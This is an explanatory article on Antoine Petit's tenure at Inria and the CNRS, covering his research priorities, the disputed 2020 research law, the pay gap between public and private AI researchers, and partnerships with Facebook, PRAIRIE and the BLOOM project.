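# Antoine Petit on AI, big technology companies and French public research

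## Who Antoine Petit is and what he thinks public research is for

Antoine Petit is a French computer scientist who led two of the country's public research organisations. From October 2014 he headed Inria, the national research institute for computer science and applied mathematics. In January 2018 he moved to the CNRS, France's national centre for scientific research, which he led until June 2026, the last four months as interim president. In both jobs he argued in public about what the state should pay scientists to do and how closely they should work with companies, including American ones.

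### Career

Petit's field is formal methods, the use of logic and mathematics to state exactly what a program should do and to prove that the program does it. He was born near Paris in June 1960, passed the agrégation in mathematics, a competitive examination for teachers, in 1982, and defended a thesis in computer science three years later, according to UP' Magazine (2018). He taught at the universities of Orléans and Paris-Sud and became a full professor at the École normale supérieure de Cachan in 1994. He ran the computer science department there from 1995 to 2001, according to *Antoine Petit*, a profile for the Berlin science conference Falling Walls.

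From 2002 he worked on research policy, first for two years at the research ministry and then for two at the CNRS. He joined Inria in 2006 and rose from director of its Paris-Rocquencourt centre to chief executive. He told deputies in 2018 that more than half of the researchers Inria hired each year were foreign, and that the number of start-ups created from its work each year had doubled. Under him Inria also funded Software Heritage, a software archive that he liked to compare to the library of Alexandria.

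Petit became interim president of the CNRS on 18 January 2018, as European Scientist reported, and President Emmanuel Macron gave him the full post on 24 January. His first term ended on 24 January 2022. The CNRS announced that he would again serve as interim president from the following day, and a decree of 9 February 2022 started his second term.

### The CNRS, Inria and the joint research units

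Inria works on computing and the mathematics close to it. The CNRS, founded in October 1939, covers almost every discipline, from particle physics to archaeology. It has nearly 35,000 staff, a budget of about €4 billion a year and ten thematic institutes, according to Maxime Michelet, a deputy who examined the choice of Petit's successor, in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 84* (2026). French law gives it six missions, including producing knowledge and providing expert assessment of scientific questions. The second of these matters for Petit's argument about advising the state.

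Most CNRS laboratories are joint research units (UMR in French), to which the CNRS and one or more universities or other bodies each contribute staff and money. Colleagues in the same laboratory may therefore have different employers. The arrangement grew out of a partnership between the CNRS and the universities in the 1960s. By 2026, nearly 110,000 people worked in these units, about three times as many as the CNRS itself employed.

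The drawback is shared ownership. Petit told deputies in 2018 that some units answer to five or six institutions. If the state judges the CNRS, the university and the engineering school by the value of the contracts each one manages, he said, they will fight over who manages a large industrial contract that their shared unit wins. He blamed the state's performance indicators for the quarrel. In his view, what matters is that the laboratory won the contract.

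French debates about these institutions involve two kinds of sovereignty. Scientific sovereignty is a country's ability to choose and carry out its own research without depending on decisions made abroad. Digital sovereignty is control over the software, computing and data that an institution relies on. A country can have one without the other, as when a laboratory chooses all its own research questions but keeps its results on a foreign company's servers. When Petit warned in 2022 that weak research spending put French sovereignty at risk, he meant the country's capacity for science and innovation. The CNRS's later move away from American software concerns digital sovereignty.

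### The programme of 16 January 2018

A president of the CNRS needs a hearing in both houses of parliament before the head of state can appoint him. Petit went before the culture and education committee of the National Assembly, the lower house, on 16 January 2018, while he still ran Inria. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 22* (2018) is the official record. He compared the French research system to a game of pick-up sticks and advised against a grand reorganisation, which would cost years while foreign institutions moved ahead. For the CNRS itself he offered six priorities:

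1. Support basic research at the best world level in every field. He wanted risky projects and a regular turnover of subjects, above all when staff numbers are flat or falling.
2. Promote work across disciplines, especially on large social problems. Biologists and mathematicians would form a team for a fixed period and keep their places in their home laboratories.
3. Work with companies on breakthrough innovations.
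4. Make French research count for more abroad. The CNRS would coordinate lobbying, a word he told the deputies not to fear, before the European Commission drafted its calls for proposals.
5. Rebuild partnerships with the universities, site by site. The CNRS would choose where to invest and explain its choices, since "not everything is excellent everywhere".
6. Bring scientific culture and expertise to decision-makers and the public.

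The list rests on an argument that Petit made in pieces over the whole hearing. Basic research, which scientists do to understand something with no product in view, comes before the rest. Industrial partnerships and scientific advice to ministers both draw on it, so a country that neglects it will run short of both, though the shortage will take years to show. Petit said that science should always care about its social and economic effects, but that these effects are rarely immediate.

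Petit listed global warming, vaccines, radicalisation and artificial intelligence among the subjects that no single discipline can handle. He said the CNRS is the only French research organisation with teams in nearly all the major fields, and concluded that its expert advice on such subjects was extremely important to the state.

This step is weaker than the others. Large universities also span the disciplines, and employing both sociologists and computer scientists does not ensure that they work together. Petit partly conceded this when he told the deputies that the CNRS ought to be the champion of interdisciplinary work but was not quite that yet. When one of them asked about fake news, he first said that Inria, the institute specialising in digital technology, had the skills to trace it to its source, and only then added that the CNRS probably had them too.

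In Petit's view, companies turn discoveries into products and jobs, and their problems show scientists what is not yet known. Four years later, he used noise to illustrate the difference between incremental and basic research. Finding materials that dampen noise is incremental research, which the CNRS also does. Turning the absorbed noise into usable energy is a basic question that nobody has yet solved, and an industrial partner has good reason to want the answer. Petit thinks a firm that needs a problem fixed within six months or a year should go elsewhere.

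Petit asked the state above all for regularity. If the CNRS stops hiring in a discipline for two years, he reasoned, fewer students will start doctorates in it, and six or seven years later there will be too few candidates when hiring resumes. For the same reason, he called for multi-year planning. He also raised the issue of researchers' low pay and recommended positions split between a public laboratory and a company as one way to keep people.

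### Who chooses the scientists

If the benefits of research arrive late, they can't guide this year's hiring, so somebody has to judge the quality of the candidates directly. The deputy Sabine Rubin pressed Petit on who that should be.

The CNRS hires researchers in two stages. A jury from the discipline, some of them elected by their peers and others appointed by the CNRS, interviews the candidates and draws up a list. An admission jury proposed by management then makes the final choice. Rubin accepted that the admission jury could make small changes to a list, for instance to balance the numbers of men and women. She argued that in 2017 it had gone much further and put peer review itself in question. In sociology and law it had cancelled one post in three and taken no sociologists, and in ancient and medieval studies it had rejected the only candidate the specialists had selected.

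Petit answered that she made the admission juries sound as if they consisted of house painters. Their members are scientists too, he said, and some also sit on the first jury. He declined to comment on the 2017 decisions, which predated his tenure. He agreed that it would make no sense for the admission jury to start from scratch. But he had learned at Inria that juries struggle to rank candidates individually and more often end up with groups of roughly equal merit. He could accept a system in which the specialists named such a group and the admission jury ranked the candidates in it according to the institution's scientific policy.

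Petit's proposal addresses the jurors' competence, but Rubin also objected to who picks them. The proposal would give management more say, because the specialists would only sort candidates into groups, and a jury chosen by management would rank them. It is also unclear whether the 2017 cases would have ended differently, since an admission jury could still leave a post empty. Even so, after the hearing 37 members of the committee voted for Petit, none voted against him, and one abstained.

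The quarrel continued after Petit's presidency ended. Arnaud Saint-Martin, a left-wing deputy and former CNRS researcher, criticised Petit in June 2026 at the hearing of Petit's successor, which Petit did not attend. Saint-Martin blamed low morale in the laboratories partly on the evaluation and competition that Petit had introduced, and on what he called Petit's "Darwinian" view of science.

### What had changed by 2022

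On 2 February 2022 Petit returned to the same committee to ask for a second term. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 27* (2022) records the motto he gave his programme, "basic research in the service of society". He again argued that basic research is, as the French term *recherche fondamentale* indicates, the foundation for everything else. Yannick Kerlogot, a deputy, told him that the press was portraying him as the candidate of industry against a rival keener on exploratory work. Petit rejected that contrast. He said that researchers see an industrial problem primarily as a source of scientific questions, and that if he assigned a researcher a subject, the researcher would not follow him.

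His position changed most clearly on advice. In 2018 he had wanted the CNRS to help ministries define and carry out their research policies. After two years of Covid-19, and of scientists giving opinions on television outside their own fields, he described a more restrained role in public debate. The CNRS had just created a unit for scientific expertise, which would set out what researchers know, what they do not know and which hypotheses are open, but would not make recommendations. The two positions are compatible, since helping a ministry plan its research is different from telling a government what to do about an epidemic, but his later position leaves political decisions more clearly to politicians.

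Artificial intelligence also became a higher priority for the CNRS. In 2018 it was one entry in a long list of subjects on which the CNRS could inform the public. In 2020 the CNRS wrote it into its performance contract with the state as one of six challenges, alongside global warming and educational inequality.

Petit had become more selective, or at least he put it more bluntly. He said the CNRS should make very good scientists even better and leave it to others to help good scientists become very good. He compared the CNRS's role to helping athletes who have already qualified for the Olympics win a medal. Joint research units would remain, but as one form of cooperation among several.

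How the CNRS applied that idea is disputed. Le Snesup (2026), the magazine of a union of university teachers, accused it of shrinking its scientific activities and withdrawing from joint units brutally, in secret and without respect for procedure. Hcéres, the national body that evaluates research, had recommended in 2023 that the CNRS continue its policy of having fewer units, so that each institute would have a manageable number of strong laboratories. The figures Michelet read out in 2026 show why. The CNRS had 89 permanent staff per unit in nuclear and particle physics and 11 in the humanities and social sciences. The recommendation and the figures concern the number of units and don't address the union's complaint about how the CNRS withdrew from them.

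The committee approved Petit again in 2022, by 21 votes to 2. One deputy, Maxime Minot, had asked why Petit should not serve as interim president until after that spring's presidential election.

### The end of his tenure

Four years later Petit did become a caretaker. His term was due to expire in February 2026, and the research ministry accepted that the appointment procedure could not produce a president in time, so it made him interim president by an order of 8 January. Michelet told the Assembly that the presidency had been vacant since 8 February, while a decision in the official bulletin of the CNRS (2026) dates the vacancy from midnight on 9 February. Petit kept all the powers of the post while it was legally vacant. On 9 February he renewed his directors' authority to sign documents until a new president took office, and he was still signing as interim president at the end of the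 month.

On 21 May 2026 Macron proposed the physicist Thierry Dauxois as Petit's successor, and he appointed him on 10 June. Dauxois had led the CNRS's physics institute since 2021 and sat on Petit's management team. He promised deputies that he would strengthen Petit's innovation policy, which he called a great success, though he said that trust inside the organisation had weakened for both internal and external reasons. He described the purpose of the CNRS in terms similar to Petit's, calling basic research "a prerequisite for our scientific sovereignty" in the CNRS's announcement of his appointment (2026).

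That same day Petit spoke on the radio station France Inter about France's lack of investment in research. He said that France was a great scientific country and that his outburst was about making sure it remained one. Franceinfo's *Le CNRS alerte sur un risque de "spirale vicieuse"* (2026), published that afternoon, still called him the chief executive of the CNRS.

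## Researchers' pay, departures to industry and public funding

At the January 2018 hearing, the deputy Emmanuelle Anthoine asked Petit about French scientists leaving for other countries, and whether the CNRS could attract the best scientists from abroad. He first discussed pay, which he called a slightly taboo subject in France. A new researcher has completed a doctorate and one or two temporary research posts, which amounts to ten to twelve years of training after secondary school. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, Petit said that France offers such a person €2,500 gross a month at best, and that a neighbouring country may offer double. He added that young researchers around Paris had trouble renting a flat and needed their parents as guarantors.

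The CNRS still recruited from all over the world. Petit explained that young scientists look at the scientific environment as well as the salary. He said that research is mostly collective work, and that a person stuck in the middle of nowhere would do it badly even on a million euros a month.

Petit did not object to French scientists going abroad as long as others came to France, even if the numbers were not equal. He feared that foreign researchers would stop coming, which he said would be a catastrophe. By that standard the CNRS was still healthy in 2022, when he told deputies that nearly a third of its new permanent researchers were foreign. But the standard only covers moves across borders, so it doesn't count the loss of a scientist who leaves a public laboratory in Paris for an American company's office in the same city.

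Petit did not mention AI researchers or salaries at technology companies in this answer. When he discussed pay in February 2022, he again compared France with its neighbours, this time Switzerland and Germany.

### Double positions

One of Petit's remedies is the double position, a post split between a public laboratory and a company. A computer scientist might spend half the week in a CNRS laboratory and the other half at a firm, with each employer paying for its share. This lets the laboratory keep a researcher it might otherwise lose, while giving the firm someone who follows the latest research. Petit said such posts were very common in the United States and much rarer in France. He also counted them among the "somewhat improvised" solutions that let France keep attracting very good researchers, and thought the country could do better.

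The difficulty is intellectual property. Suppose the computer scientist thinks of a faster way to train a model while at the laboratory, then makes it work at the company. Both employers have a claim to it. In a joint research unit, the CNRS and its partners also have to agree among themselves before they can agree with the company. Petit told the deputies that if the Americans had solved the problem, the French should be able to do the same. The American example is a reason to think that a solution exists, but laboratories would still have to work out the contract terms.

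Double positions also have a drawback that Petit did not discuss. They let a laboratory keep half the time of a researcher who would otherwise have left, but if she would have stayed anyway, the laboratory loses half her time.

### The Villani report

In March 2018 the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani completed a report on AI for the prime minister. His team included Marc Schoenauer, a research director at Inria, which Petit had just left. Villani, Schoenauer and colleagues (2018) put a new researcher's salary at about 1.7 times the minimum wage, which was then roughly the €2,500 that Petit had quoted. They accepted that public research could never match the GAFAM (Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft), but they argued, as Petit had not, that the gap had become so wide that it discouraged even young graduates who were attached to public research. They wrote that starting salaries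 had to at least double.

They also made a detailed proposal for the double position. A civil servant could spend around 50% of her time in a company and receive a competitive private salary, which would require abolishing a rule that limited such extra pay. A university lecturer would have to find someone to take over her courses. If the company covered the cost and a replacement did the teaching, the university could not refuse. Years in industry would no longer count against a researcher when she came up for promotion or drew her pension.

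Villani and colleagues listed several options for intellectual property without choosing one. The partners could negotiate a fair division of the rights and of the value created. The public side could give up its rights altogether if the company was clearly European. The partners could also separate basic from applied work and divide the rights accordingly, which Villani and colleagues said was the practice in Germany. The second option would have excluded the American firms that were competing hardest for AI researchers.

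Villani and colleagues agreed with Petit on low pay and on shared positions, but they had less faith in the French scientific environment. They said that researchers spent too much time applying for money, and that only about 12% of applications to the national research agency (ANR) had succeeded in 2016 and 2017. They described permanent jobs as one of the last advantages French research had over its competitors, and often the only argument for accepting "ridiculous" salaries. Job security was therefore a sensitive subject when the government started work on a new research law.

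### The "Darwinian" law

Petit helped prepare that law. He, Villani and Sylvie Retailleau, then president of Université Paris-Saclay, led the working group on research funding, Villani told a joint hearing of two committees of the Assemblée nationale. A separate group dealt with jobs and careers.

On 26 November 2019, Petit called for an "ambitious, unequal" law in the business newspaper Les Echos, repeating the word "unequal" for emphasis, and described the law as "virtuous and Darwinian". It would encourage the scientists, teams, laboratories and institutions that were *les plus performants* internationally. Some English reports translated this as "the most efficient", but "the best-performing" is closer.

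Researchers objected strongly. In Le Monde's *Le darwinisme social appliqué à la recherche est une absurdité* (2019), sixteen researchers complained that competition was driving out cooperation in science policy. They also objected that an unequal law would make denying equality a legal principle, although equality is part of the French national motto. A week later, the researchers' union SNCS-FSU asked in *La loi pour la recherche que nous voulons* (2019) whether the president of the CNRS thought he was the head of a company. Times Higher Education's *Backlash over call for ‘Darwinism’ in French research funding* (2020) reported an open letter from leading CNRS scientists, including the president of its scientific council, and a petition with nearly 15,000 signatures and the support of 39 academic societies.

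The petitioners wrote that natural selection favours individuals that survive and reproduce, sometimes at the expense of the group or even the species. On that reading, a Darwinian policy could produce very successful laboratories but a weaker research system. They asked instead for more time for research, better funding and more permanent posts.

Petit told Times Higher Education in January 2020 that his reference to Darwin was "not fully appropriate" from a specialist's point of view, but he still defended unequal funding. He said that France had to attract the best scientists and support the best teams, and that dividing money equally among all institutions would be useless. Everybody can play football, he said, but not everybody can play in the Champions League. By 10 February he had written another article, for Le Monde, whose headline called for an "ambitious and virtuous" law and left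 out "inegalitarian" and "Darwinian", the other two adjectives he had used earlier.

Petit's critics objected on practical as well as moral grounds. Philippe Huneman, a philosopher of biology at the CNRS, said that concentrating money on a few laboratories would make science more conservative and less exploratory, and that insecure jobs would push more academics towards fraud. In *A Threat to the Quality of Academic Research in France*, he also warned that Petit's plans would sharply reduce the number of permanent positions. Brette (2020), in *L’obscurantisme de l’excellence*, cited studies that found spreading research money more effective than concentrating it.

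The comparison with football doesn't answer this, because a club qualifies for the Champions League on past results, while a funder has to pay for future work, and a laboratory's reputation may rest on ideas that are ten years old. Petit had a better case against equal shares, since almost any grant system gives some teams more than others. The dispute was over how large the differences should be, and "Darwinian" suggested that they should be very large.

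Petit tried to allay concerns about permanent posts. He said he would be "very surprised" if the law abolished tenure for junior researchers. He expected an experimental career track for a small proportion of academics, who would get tenure later than usual.

### What the 2020 law changed

Parliament passed the law at the end of the year. The *Loi n° 2020-1674 du 24 décembre 2020 de programmation de la recherche* (2020) sets out a programme for research spending from 2021 to 2030 and has twelve articles on making scientific careers more attractive. It requires the government to report to parliament every year on how it is carrying out the programme and calls for an update at least every three years. The law also created junior professorships, which start with a fixed-term contract and can lead to a permanent post, much as Petit had predicted.

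In February 2022 Petit told the Assemblée nationale that new researchers now earned at least twice the minimum wage. He called this much better than before but nothing exceptional for people with 13 to 15 years of training, who he said could earn one and a half to two times as much in Switzerland or Germany. He also said researchers' bonuses were by far the lowest among senior civil servants. Going from 1.7 to 2 times the minimum wage is an increase of about 18% relative to that wage, while Villani and colleagues had asked for an increase of at least 100%.

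Petit then turned from salaries to the money new researchers get to start a team. He said that CNRS recruits are often 33 or 34 and want to lead their own group. The deputy Pascale Cesar said that the CNRS had offered them €10,000 on average in 2020, while many English-speaking universities offered several hundred thousand over three or four years. Petit proposed €200,000 for each of the 250 or so researchers the CNRS hires every year. This would cost €50 million, or about 2% of the state's annual grant to the CNRS.

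He also wanted the ANR to accept between 30% and 35% of applications. Below that, he said, the system becomes a lottery, and scientists spend too much time writing proposals and not enough carrying them out. This position is far from how his opponents portrayed him in 2019. A funder that accepts a third of applications is still selective, but it supports far more teams than one that accepts 12%.

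### Public and private pay in AI

Sifted's *‘There’s a war for the top 1%’* (2024) reports that research and engineering jobs at AI companies in Paris typically paid between €55,000 and €130,000 a year in September 2024, depending on experience. The range is based on information from two people with direct knowledge of pay at AI companies, one of whom said that Mistral, a French developer of language models, paid about 15% more. Large American companies could pay much more, and the co-founder of one start-up recalled a candidate who had been offered three times the salary by such a company.

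The gross minimum wage was then about €1,767 a month, so twice the minimum wage came to about €42,400 a year. That March, a government commission on AI had proposed that public AI researchers earn at least €80,000, according to Badaoui (2026) in *Mobilité des chercheurs et restrictions américaines*, a study for the French think tank Ifri.

| Position | Gross pay per year |
|---|---|
| New public researcher, January 2018 (Petit's figure) | €30,000 at best |
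| New public researcher at twice the minimum wage, September 2024 | about €42,400 |
| AI researcher or engineer at a company in Paris, September 2024 (Sifted) | €55,000 to €130,000 |
| Public AI researcher, as proposed in March 2024 (Badaoui) | from €80,000 |

Private companies paid from about 30% more than the public starting salary to about three times as much. The top figure is for experienced people, so the fair comparison for a beginner is closer to the lower one. The real gap may be larger, because civil-service salaries do not automatically rise with the minimum wage and a researcher's pay can fall below the promised multiple of it. Private pay also seemed to be rising when Sifted collected its figures.

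A salary of €80,000 at a public laboratory would be well within the private range. It would also be nearly twice what a new historian or chemist earns in the same organisation. Badaoui accepts that paying new AI researchers this much raises questions of fairness and cost, but thinks the need to close France's technological gap can justify it.

### Pay, research money or computing power

Pay is the most obvious reason to leave a public laboratory for a company, but moves between companies show that it is not the only motive. Of 50 researchers and engineers Sifted looked at who had joined Mistral within a year, eight had come from Meta and six from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Founders and recruiters told Sifted that such people wanted to be close to decisions or believed in the purpose of a smaller company. These are employers describing their own staff, so their accounts are probably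 somewhat flattering. Most of these people were also well paid already, and it is easier to put a company's mission ahead of pay on €90,000 than on €42,000 while paying rent in Paris.

Researchers may also leave for industry because it has more computing power. Villani and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the facilities of the large private companies were out of all proportion to those of public laboratories, and they asked for a supercomputer designed for AI research. They also noted that most AI research projects can manage with dozens of graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models, and that only some need thousands. Large language models have since increased that number. Badaoui now says that Europe lacks large-scale computing, private investment and the ability to keep its scientists. A higher public salary might be enough for a mathematician who studies why large language models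 work, but it would not make up for the missing machines for someone who wants to train the largest ones.

The best recent evidence on research money comes from the United States, where the Trump administration cut research grants, restricted student visas and put universities under political pressure. In March 2025, 75% of the scientists who answered a poll by the journal Nature said they were considering leaving the country. Nature also found that American scientists' applications for jobs in Canada were 41% higher in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. Badaoui, who collects these figures, attributes the change to funding, visas and academic freedom, not to better salaries elsewhere. She warns against calling this a brain drain, since actual departures remain few and hard to count.

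Under Petit, the CNRS set up Choose CNRS, a programme for foreign researchers under threat, particularly Americans. Aix-Marseille University took in 31 American researchers from September 2025. These numbers are small compared with the United States' lead in AI talent. By one count that Badaoui cites, 57% of the world's elite AI researchers work in the United States and 4% work in France.

Researchers move for different reasons. When a young AI researcher in Paris chooses a company over the CNRS, the reason is most likely pay, because the difference in salary is large and she can stay in the same city. Computing power matters most to a smaller group that trains very large models. For moves between countries, the American case points to research money and working conditions, which supports what Petit said about the scientific environment in 2018. His argument also implies a need for regular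 public funding, since a good environment depends on it.

### The warning of June 2026

Petit made that point on France Inter on 10 June 2026, and franceinfo summed it up as a warning of a "vicious spiral" caused by underinvestment. His 2022 testimony helps explain how such a spiral could work. The state's grant to the CNRS was more than €2.7 billion in 2021, and salaries took up over 84% of it, compared with 80% in 2010. Yet the number of jobs the grant paid for fell by nearly 11%, or about 3,000, over the same period. The CNRS therefore had fewer people and less money for their work. If good candidates go elsewhere as a result, Petit said, France will notice only five or ten years later. The CNRS had increased its income from other sources by more than 10%, which partly offset the decline.

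Petit told deputies in 2022 that French public and private spending on research and development had been stuck at 2.2% of GDP for 25 years, and that France was the only major scientific country in this position. Badaoui gives the same percentage for 2022, equal to €58.9 billion. The old European target is 3%, with 1% from the state and 2% from companies, and Petit said that each was about three-quarters of the way there. At the 2022 level of GDP, reaching the target would take roughly another €20 billion a year. Two-thirds of that would have to come from companies, so most of the gap would remain even if the government did everything Petit asked.

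Public research funding has since fallen. Badaoui reports cuts of €493 million to the national research budget in 2025. SNCS-FSU's *Le scientifique et le militaire* (2026) puts the CNRS's loss at €500 million after two years of restrictions, and says that research organisations and universities have no available cash left. The two figures may overlap, so they should not be added together. If the union's figure is right, the CNRS lost about an eighth of its annual budget. The starting grants Petit proposed in 2022 would have cost a tenth of that loss.

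## Working with technology companies, from Facebook to the BLOOM language model

Most of the research money that France lacks would have to come from companies. At the January 2018 hearing, the deputy Anne Brugnera asked Petit how the CNRS could get French firms to invest more. Drawing on his experience at Inria, he said that foreign companies were often more used to working with academic scientists than French ones, and often easier to work with, but that there were exceptions and French firms were changing.

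Petit believed companies both used discoveries and raised new questions. He said the days of setting basic research against technology transfer were fortunately over. He cited Inria's agreements with Facebook, Samsung, Fujitsu and the French groups Orange and Safran. In the Assemblée nationale's record, he credits them all to the institute's scientific excellence.

Two months later, government inspectors finished an audit of how Inria passed its research on to companies. Lartail, Kallenbach and colleagues (2018), in *Audit de l'Institut national de recherche en informatique et en automatique (INRIA)*, agreed that excellence attracted partners, since the heads of industrial laboratories read Inria's papers. But it mainly attracted large digital groups that did a lot of research themselves. Inria's reputation mattered less to small firms and to large ones outside computing.

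The auditors also give reasons why French firms could be harder to work with. Many could not absorb research at Inria's level. Their research departments preferred subsidised joint projects to contracts they had to pay for in full, because the research tax credit usually went to the company as a whole rather than to the department. Inria had its own failings, including a shortage of marketing skills in some centres.

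Inria earned only €5.7 million from contract research for companies in 2016, or 2.47% of its budget, and about a tenth of its teams earned more than half of that income. Seven comparable French institutes earned between 3 and 14 times as much per full-time researcher. Petit had led Inria for only part of the period the auditors studied, but judging by these figures, the agreements he listed look more like a sign of prestige than a source of money.

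The auditors found that Inria's researchers disagreed about the scientific value of industrial problems. Some said that companies had raised basic questions they would never have come across among academics, and had given them data to test their algorithms. Others, possibly the majority, saw such work as a service that was not part of their job.

### Joint laboratories and scattered teams

In a joint laboratory, a company and a public institution both fund a research programme that usually lasts years. Petit called the CNRS's record with such laboratories remarkable, but said they were not always the best tool. They suit a firm with a steady supply of questions in one field. If a problem needs specialists who work in different cities, he thought it could be better to link teams from several joint research units without moving them. He said the company rarely minds whether a team is in Nantes,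 Bordeaux or Strasbourg.

The two forms can overlap. I-TireLab, which the CNRS describes in a 2026 booklet on its AI research, is a joint laboratory with the tyre maker Michelin, but its public researchers come from one unit in Grenoble and another in Poitiers.

Petit wanted several forms because industries differ in how fast they move and how they protect ideas. Software, for instance, does not lead to patents the way other inventions do. A start-up can't wait while the CNRS's lawyers and then a university's lawyers study its contract. After six months, he said, the start-up will either have disappeared or no longer need the help.

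Petit had also complained that the partners in a shared unit fight over who manages its contracts. Lartail and colleagues called this rivalry paradoxical too, but they noted that Inria and the CNRS had not held a joint management meeting on technology transfer since 2015, a period when Petit was running Inria. Later, as head of the CNRS, he addressed the problem through a framework agreement with Inria, in which the two undertook to have a single signatory for contracts (CNRS, 2022). This removes one source of delay, though many shared laboratories must also consult a university.

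### Facebook's laboratory in Paris

Facebook opened its Paris laboratory in June 2015, eight months after Petit took over Inria. It joined the Facebook AI Research (FAIR) teams in California and New York. Facebook (2015) said it chose Paris because France had some of the best researchers in the world, and that it had an agreement with Inria for joint studies. It hoped the work would improve its News Feed, photos and search. According to Gènéthique's *Artificial intelligence* (2015), a summary of a French television report, the company also took the research tax credit into account when choosing Paris.

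Facebook's agreement with Inria was looser than a joint laboratory. In a list it gave the auditors in 2017, Inria reported joint laboratories with Microsoft Research and Alcatel-Lucent, and partnership agreements or programmes of action with Facebook, Samsung and Fujitsu.

Facebook paid for its own laboratory and staff. It shared the training of doctoral students with public laboratories through a French scheme called CIFRE. The company employs the student for three years with a state subsidy, and an academic and the company's researchers supervise the thesis together. The student gets a salary and access to far more computing power than most universities have. The public laboratory gets a full-time researcher on a subject that interests both sides, but little money. Between 2012 and 2016, Inria earned an average of €8,711 a year from each doctorate it ran with a company.

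On 22 January 2018, six days after Petit's hearing, Facebook promised to spend another €10 million in France over five years. Meyer (2018) reported in *Facebook Is Making Big Investments in Europe in a Continent-Wide Charm Offensive* that it would double the number of AI scientists in Paris to 60 and increase doctoral places from 10 to 40. Facebook (2018) later gave the starting number of doctoral places as 15, and said it had also paid for ten servers for French public institutions. The promised money was about €2 million a year, less than 1% of Inria's budget, and not all of it was for Inria.

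FAIR published its research and gave away much of its software. Facebook, by then renamed Meta, said in *AI Research Assistant (PhD)*, an advertisement for doctoral posts, that it expected a student's work to be open science and open source at both institutions. This policy produced FAISS, a program that searches very large collections for similar items, which several database companies have built on. French laboratories and Facebook's competitors could therefore use the same results, but Facebook was still in the best position to profit from them because it had billions of pictures to apply them to. Agence France-Presse's *Facebook opens new artificial intelligence lab in Paris* (2015) pointed out that better analysis of images and videos would open up new advertising opportunities.

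### PRAIRIE

Public institutions run the PRAIRIE institute in Paris with contributions from companies, whereas at FAIR a company ran the laboratory and public institutions contributed. The CNRS, Inria and PSL University set up PRAIRIE in 2018 with companies including Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and French manufacturers such as Valeo and Groupe PSA. By its official opening in October 2019, the Institut Pasteur and the Université de Paris had joined the public side, and PRAIRIE (2019) listed 16 companies. Petit was on that day's programme as a speaker for the CNRS, alongside people from Amazon, DeepMind and Facebook.

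The state provided the core funding. According to OSCAR's *Prairie Institute*, PRAIRIE was one of four AI institutes that the government selected in April 2019 on the advice of an international jury, and the four shared €75 million. The model for these institutes came from the report by Villani and colleagues. The English version is on the website of AI for Humanity, the government's AI strategy. In it, public money covers an institute's running costs and a few research projects, and companies join as affiliates and sign framework agreements on how to share intellectual property.

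PRAIRIE's scientists came mostly from its public founders. It began with 36 chairs (funded positions for established researchers) and nine smaller awards for younger ones. It later reported 48 chairs, 79 doctoral students and 38 postdoctoral researchers, but only 13 industrial partners. Its basic research results were to circulate freely among scientists everywhere. The framework agreements mattered for applied work with companies, which was a separate aim. This resembles the German practice of dividing rights between basic and applied work, one of the options Villani and colleagues had described.

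In December 2021 the four institutes reviewed their own first years in Université Côte d'Azur's *Premier bilan du réseau des 3IA*. PRAIRIE had set up working groups of academic and industrial researchers on self-driving cars and digital health, helped create new degrees, and trained automotive engineers. Its 2021 summer school with the Grenoble institute drew 300 participants of 52 nationalities. A manager at the car-parts maker Faurecia wrote that PRAIRIE's teams concentrated on basic research but understood how a manufacturer operates. Petit had hoped for this, but the praise comes from a partner, and the review mentions no product that a company developed with PRAIRIE.

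Five years after the institute began, the government was satisfied enough to give it a new grant. According to the Institut Curie, the grant was €75 million, as much as all four institutes had shared in 2019. Google and Meta were still among the institute's partners.

### Who employs the researchers and who picks the subjects

Critics of such partnerships can argue that the public pays to train researchers whom dominant firms then hire, and that these firms influence what public laboratories study. Passebon (2015), in *Ces Français ont un incroyable talent*, already described Facebook, Twitter, Google and IBM fighting over French AI specialists, and remarked that France had not managed to create its own Google.

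*Career Paths of Former META FAIR Researchers* (2025), a study by the French consultancy Asterès that Meta paid for, has the best figures on where people from the Paris laboratory went. Asterès used LinkedIn profiles to trace 123 people who had worked or studied there since 2015. After it excluded students who had not finished, 101 people remained, of whom 66 still worked for Meta. Among the others, nine were at Mistral AI, six at Google DeepMind in Paris, three at the non-profit AI laboratory Kyutai, and three in French public research.

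Three people out of 101 is a poor return for the public laboratories that helped to supervise the doctorates. The result is better for France as a whole, since Asterès found that 93% of the group still worked in the country. Two of Mistral's three founders and three of Kyutai's six had been at FAIR Paris, though Asterès accepts that it cannot prove their time there caused these ventures to succeed. There is also no comparison group. Without a Facebook laboratory in Paris, some of these people might have stayed at Inria or the CNRS, and others might have moved to California.

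The charge that companies steer research is harder to test. Petit said that researchers would not follow him if he assigned a subject, and the same presumably applies to companies. The audit of Inria partly supports him. Almost all the researchers who worked with companies told the inspectors that they did so only when the problem interested them scientifically. Inria could also turn companies down because so little of its budget came from contracts.

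A company can influence what researchers study without giving orders. If it offers doctoral places, processors and data for some subjects and not others, a team short of all three has a good reason to choose the supported subjects. Facebook wrote in 2018 that some of the students it supported would work on "topics of interest to FAIR" under their professors' direction. Grants without conditions leave scientists more freedom, although the company still chooses whom to fund. Google's *Investing in France's AI Ecosystem* mentions such grants for French researchers and gives the example of a project on training neural networks, led by Francis Bach of Inria and Alexandre d'Aspremont of the CNRS.

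Lartail and colleagues were more concerned about Inria's choice of partners. They warned it against turning too much towards the large American digital companies, which had big budgets for patronage, because French firms were difficult to work with. They wanted Inria to make more effort to adapt to French companies' needs. Petit described the same problem when he said that foreign firms were easier to deal with, but that is no reason for a public institute to work only with them.

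### BLOOM

The state supplied the computing power for BLOOM, a language model released in July 2022, which public laboratories usually lack, and the company Hugging Face organised much of the work. French entrepreneurs founded Hugging Face in New York, and it runs a website for sharing AI models. It coordinated BigScience, a year-long project in which more than a thousand researchers from universities and companies around the world chose the training texts, designed the model and tested it. Most were volunteers whose employers kept paying them. Engineers from Nvidia and Microsoft helped with the software.

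The project trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a supercomputer owned by GENCI, the French agency for scientific computing, and housed in a CNRS computing centre near Paris. The training lasted about three and a half months, from March to July 2022, and used over a million hours of processor time on 384 Nvidia A100 graphics processors. GENCI and the CNRS contributed computing time worth an estimated €3 million, a figure that excludes the participants' salaries.

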